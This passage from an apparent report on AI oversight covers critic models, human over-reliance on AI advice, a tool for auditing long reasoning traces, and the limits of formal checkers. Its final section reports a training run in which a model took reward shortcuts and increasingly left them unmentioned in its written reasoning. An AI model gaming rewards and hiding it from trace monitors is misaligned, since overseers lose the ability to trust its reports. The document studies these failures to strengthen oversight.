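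Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that the location of each error was known. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes per item. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

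CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. In general, the more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they missed about as few bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than people working without it. So the person contributed to oversight mainly by removing bad comments.

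A critic can also help decide which answers people should review. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, and sent those it criticised to a second reviewer. The reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the critique had found a serious problem. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Some reviewers may have agreed because the critique persuaded them, but the difference suggests that a critic can make review time much more productive.

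These results are out of date as a measure of critics, and they came from short pieces of code. A bug that depends on several distant parts of a program may have no single location, and McAleese and colleagues did not test such bugs.

More recent studies focus on whether people can tell when a model's help is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so for people too, rejecting a wrong answer was easier than finding the right one.

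*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had a better outcome. Participants reviewed court cases for default judgments, which are rulings against a party that has not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. But this assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked, so following it was usually a good policy. The other study selected questions that were hard for the model, and people followed its wrong advice on them most of the time. Such questions are where an overseer most needs independent human judgement.

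How a reviewer receives help may therefore matter as much as the quality of the help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same imbalance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that over-reliance falls when people must decide for themselves before seeing the advice. A reviewer of a reasoning trace could mark the first error before opening the critic's comments. This would lose most of the time the critic saves, so it may be best to do it only on a sample, to measure how much reviewers depend on the critic.

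### Auditing tools for long traces

Reasoning models can produce traces of tens of thousands of tokens, which is too much for a person to read closely. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns such a trace into a map. The tool splits the text where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggest a change of direction, then has a model group the pieces into larger stages, such as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point. A second part of the tool reads the trace piece by piece, keeping a summary of what came before, and marks suspected problems on the map. It can call on outside tools to check a claim.

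To test the tool, the team had GPT-5.4 plant errors in long traces that had seemed correct, and kept 130 after checking them by hand. One trace calculates the chance that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The planted errors include an integral evaluated as 1/4 instead of 1/8, but the final answer, 1/4, is correct, so checking only the answer would miss them.

The table shows the results with the best and worst of the five models that ran the audit. Precision is the share of flags that were right.

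| Planted problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: recall / precision | Qwen3-32B: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant reasoning | 88% / 86% | 85% / 78% |
| Unsafe content | 97% / 100% | 94% / 86% |
| Wrong fact | 67% / 64% | 38% / 40% |
| Faulty logic | 48% / 80% | 26% / 52% |
| Wrong arithmetic or notation | 86% / 86% | 42% / 51% |

The overall F1 scores, 82.3 and 66.3, overstate how well the tool finds reasoning errors because they include redundant reasoning and unsafe content, which are the easiest categories here and don't make a step wrong. Even with the best model, the tool missed more than half of the logical errors. An overseer could use it to choose where to start reading, but an unflagged passage may still contain a faulty inference.

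Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people find errors faster with the map. Their tool also covers only fixed traces, so it does not yet help with agents whose steps depend on tool outputs.

### What external checks can miss

A formal checker works only on formal statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original problem. Kumar and Cohen likewise limit their claims to puzzles with exact rules. Much ordinary reasoning, such as weighing conflicting evidence in a medical case, has no agreed formal version to check.

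Critics and auditing tools work on ordinary text but raise false alarms, which become more of a burden as the model being checked improves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of faulty traces and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half of 100 traces are faulty, it raises 40 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If only 10 are faulty, it raises 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so more than half of the flagged traces a reviewer checks are sound.

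Every check that reads a trace depends on what the model writes down. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a good score without doing the task as intended, and the share of these shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

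Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before, so the pressure probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

If shortcuts grew in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone counting shortcuts by reading the traces would have seen a fall of about a tenth while the true number rose by about a quarter. Checking the answer might not have helped either, because a successful shortcut earns the score.

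These were shortcuts, and nobody has shown that ordinary mistakes such as 6 × 5 = 35 disappear from the text in the same way. Still, the result is a reason for caution about training on error locations. Methods such as VPPO reward the steps that a checker passes, so a model might learn to write steps that satisfy the checker without reasoning any better. An overseer could use one checker for training and keep a different one out of training, so that at least one source of error locations doesn't influence what the model learns to write.
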